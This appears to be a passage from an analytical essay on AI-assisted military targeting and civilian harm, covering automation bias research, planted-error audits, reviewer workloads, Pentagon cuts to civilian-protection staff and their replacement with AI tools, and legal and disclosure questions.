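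A good comparison would use a random sample of strikes, including those after which nobody reported harm. It would also need to be fairly large. If 5 percent of strikes go disastrously wrong, the chance that a sample of 20 includes none of them is:

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

With 60 strikes, that chance falls to about 5 percent. Finding out what happened in each place takes the most work, especially where investigators cannot travel.

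The Army stopped funding a database that could have supported this work. It had finished three of five planned test releases, which included standard incident reports and data storage, and the first working version was due on 1 October 2025. According to the Department of War Inspector General, the Pentagon's civilian protection center needed the database for three of the nine purposes Congress had given the center.

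### Noticing people the estimate missed

In 2022, Lewis and Ilachinski proposed four uses of AI to warn a crew before it fires:

- detect people who arrive near the target
- compare the images behind the collateral damage estimate with newer ones, and flag changes such as extra cars outside a house
- recognise that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the crew was following
- spot protected symbols, such as a red cross or red crescent

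The techniques already existed, but using them requires newer images and more surveillance time, and produces false alarms, which people may learn to ignore. An alert must also arrive early enough for the crew to hold fire or steer the weapon away.

An arrival alert would address a common problem, but perhaps not the deadliest one. In the military files that Khan examined, late arrivals were a factor in many cases but accounted for few of the casualties. Families already hidden indoors would not trigger an alert. Comparing images can also miss civilians, because it reveals a change only if the older image was taken before the change. At Minab, where the site had become a school years earlier, two recent images would both have shown a school.

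The only field evidence Lewis and Ilachinski's summary cites comes from Australian experiments with recognising symbols. They also examined a drone strike in Afghanistan and identified tools that might have helped prevent it. This is a reasonable way to find ideas, but choosing the right alarm is much easier when the mistake is already known. They call their work a first step. A stronger test would run the software on recorded video of many strikes, some harmful and some not, and count the useful and false warnings.

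### Keeping people from relying too much on the machine

To reduce anchoring, software could hide its casualty estimate until the officer has entered their own. This takes time, and the officer needs to see the underlying images and records, because a summary written by the software would already reflect the software's assessment.

In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people chose food substitutions with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But people gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so officers under pressure might look for ways around them.

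The military evidence is less encouraging. Holbrook's participants gave their own answers first and still reversed most of them when the robot disagreed. A recorded first estimate would still help an auditor. If an officer enters 10, sees the software's estimate of 2 and changes the answer to 2, the auditor can see that the software may have influenced the decision.

Another proposal is to require officers to record a reason as well as a number. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) reports that people made fewer automation bias errors in a simulated flight task when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But in a 1998 simulator study of professional pilots by Mosier and colleagues, imposing accountability had no significant effect, although pilots who said they felt accountable did check more. Officers are probably more like the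 pilots, since they already answer for their decisions, so requiring a written reason may add little, and it would add nothing if a language model wrote the reason. A better rule would require the officer to cite at least one piece of evidence that did not come from the software.

Planted errors test whether people are still checking. At airports, software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave some participants practice with rare automation failures before they ran a simulated industrial process. Those participants then checked the system's advice more thoroughly, but the training did not eliminate inadequate checking. The experiment had only 24 participants.

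The method should transfer well to military exercises, where staff could hide an outdated building record in a target file. It is more dangerous in live operations, because someone might strike a planted target if the system failed to remove it. Judging one officer also takes many tests. If an officer finds 16 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 94 percent.

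Adding a second reviewer may not reduce errors, since another experiment by Skitka and colleagues in 2000 found that two-person crews were as prone to automation errors as people working alone. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow wrong advice, but no more likely to notice problems that the system had failed to flag. In targeting, a school missing from a database is a problem that the system would fail to flag.

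A limit on strikes per reviewer would protect the time needed for all these checks. American rules for cervical smears similarly bar a technician from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and they require the laboratory to recheck at least 10 percent of the cases found negative. The recheck may be the more useful model for targeting, because strikes with low casualty estimates get the least attention. A military could not use the slide limit to work out how many strikes a reviewer can safely handle, since a target file may take minutes or days to check.

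If a force wants to strike 1,000 targets a day and give each one 30 minutes of independent review, it needs 500 hours of work a day, or about 63 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. With 10 reviewers, it could check only 160 targets a day, so strictly requiring this review would slow the campaign.

*How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues that the volume and speed of targeting can make human approval nominal. This fits the accounts of short checks in Gaza, although the other reporting doesn't support the paper's claim that Claude identified the school in Minab. The paper also objects to limits that only one side observes, because they slow that side down without making wars more humane overall, and calls for international commitments that states can verify. The objection is strongest against a cap that slows every strike, and weaker against a check that stops a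 force from wasting missiles on the wrong building.

### Civilian-harm staff

Some safeguards depend on people whose main job is to question a strike. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* of 2022 created teams to explain the civilian environment to commanders, cells to assess harm after operations, and red teams to look for mistaken identifications. CIVIC (2024), a civilian protection organisation, reported that nearly all of the 166 planned positions had been filled. The inspector general found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four.

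ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* reports that in early 2025 Hegseth offered top commanders three options for the civilian protection programme: cut 65 percent of the staff, keep a small office in Washington, or end the programme. Nine chose the 65 percent cut, the option that kept the most staff, and two asked to keep everything. The actual cuts went deeper than 65 percent.

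| Staff | Before the cuts | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole programme | A little under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command | 16 | 1 |

The first and third rows come from ProPublica's sources, and the second comes from *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Other accounts put Central Command's earlier staff at 10. ProPublica estimates that the whole programme cost about $80 million a year before the cuts, including $7 million for the center.

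Nobody has measured how many civilians these staff protected. Central Command told Hegseth's office that cutting them would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. This warning is some evidence that the staff reduced that risk, because commanders had no obvious reason to defend a programme that only slowed them down, but it is still a judgement. Even the full staff of 16 would have had more than 60 targets each on the first day of the Iran war, so they might still have missed the error at Minab.

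### Software in place of staff

While it lost staff, the center developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments of civilian harm, according to an unreleased Pentagon report that Turse describes. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, a summary of his article, adds that service members use Maven and the generative AI platform AskSage to assess the civilian environment.

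No accuracy figures for the assistant appear to be public. It could plausibly help sort reports or match different spellings of a place name, which reviewers failed to do for one report from Mosul. But it cannot visit bombed houses, and if its developers train it on past assessments, it may learn to reject the kinds of reports that reviewers wrongly rejected.

The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, which also relies on Turse's reporting, quotes a defense official's claim that Maven offers a "better layer of protection" for civilians, but gives no supporting data. The claim could be true, since Maven can combine more information than a small team could read. But the Minab site reportedly went through Maven and still ended up on the target list. The Pentagon could test the claim by giving the same target files, some with known errors, to Maven users,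 to civilian-harm staff, and to both groups working together.

### What the law requires now

Congress has required the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to operate the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the requirement for the center. Both requirements were still in force when the inspector general reported a year later.

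The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its policy, which the law requires it to have. Just Security published an argument that the Pentagon is violating both the policy and federal law. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* quotes Representative Adam Smith telling the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now". The Joint Staff maintained that the department's components still meet their legal duties. The Pentagon's policy chief partly agreed with the inspector general's recommendations but rejected the need for a plan to ensure compliance.

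In April 2026 that official, Elbridge Colby, proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff. ProPublica reports that the commanders supported the proposal, which would let regional commands rebuild their teams and would move the center from the Army to the Joint Staff. Colby's memo emphasised investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims, all of which come after a strike. The Pentagon had announced no decision by early October. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported in September that the United States would send no delegation to a NATO headquarters meeting of a group it had co-founded.

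### Outside investigation and disclosure

Investigators from outside the command that ordered a strike have less reason to protect its decisions. They need access to classified files and ideally to the site, and getting it can be slow and dangerous. The revised Somali death toll shows that outside information can correct an official finding, though in that case the correction took seven years.

That correction was possible because Africa Command accepts reports from the public. Southern Command, which has directed the boat strikes in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific, told Airwars that it lacked the infrastructure to handle reports of civilian harm, according to Truthout. The command assessed that none of its 2025 operations were likely to have caused civilian casualties. That finding is weak evidence that no civilians were harmed, because the command had no working way to receive reports.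 In May 2026 the Department of War Inspector General announced an evaluation of the command's targeting cycle.

Internal watchdogs also have limits. Just Security notes that the Pentagon's inspector general was dismissed during the civilian-harm evaluation, and that his successor's past ties to the Trump administration raised concerns about independence. A former head of harm assessments at the center told The Intercept (2026) that the resulting report was a "whitewash". Even so, it was critical enough that the Joint Staff asked to have several conclusions removed.

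Disclosing cutoffs would let outsiders check whether a force had loosened its rules. The main objection is that an enemy who knows the cutoff is five might keep six civilians beside every launcher. A military could reduce that risk by giving current values to a legislative committee and publishing them after the campaign. It could disclose its use of AI in the same way, by recording which tools proposed or ranked each target and later releasing separate totals for strikes and civilian casualties with and without those tools.

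Publishing a report on civilian casualties need not be expensive. The Pentagon estimated that preparing its report for 2025 cost about $2,450, though that presumably excludes most of the work of assessing the strikes. There is no direct evidence that disclosure reduces civilian deaths.
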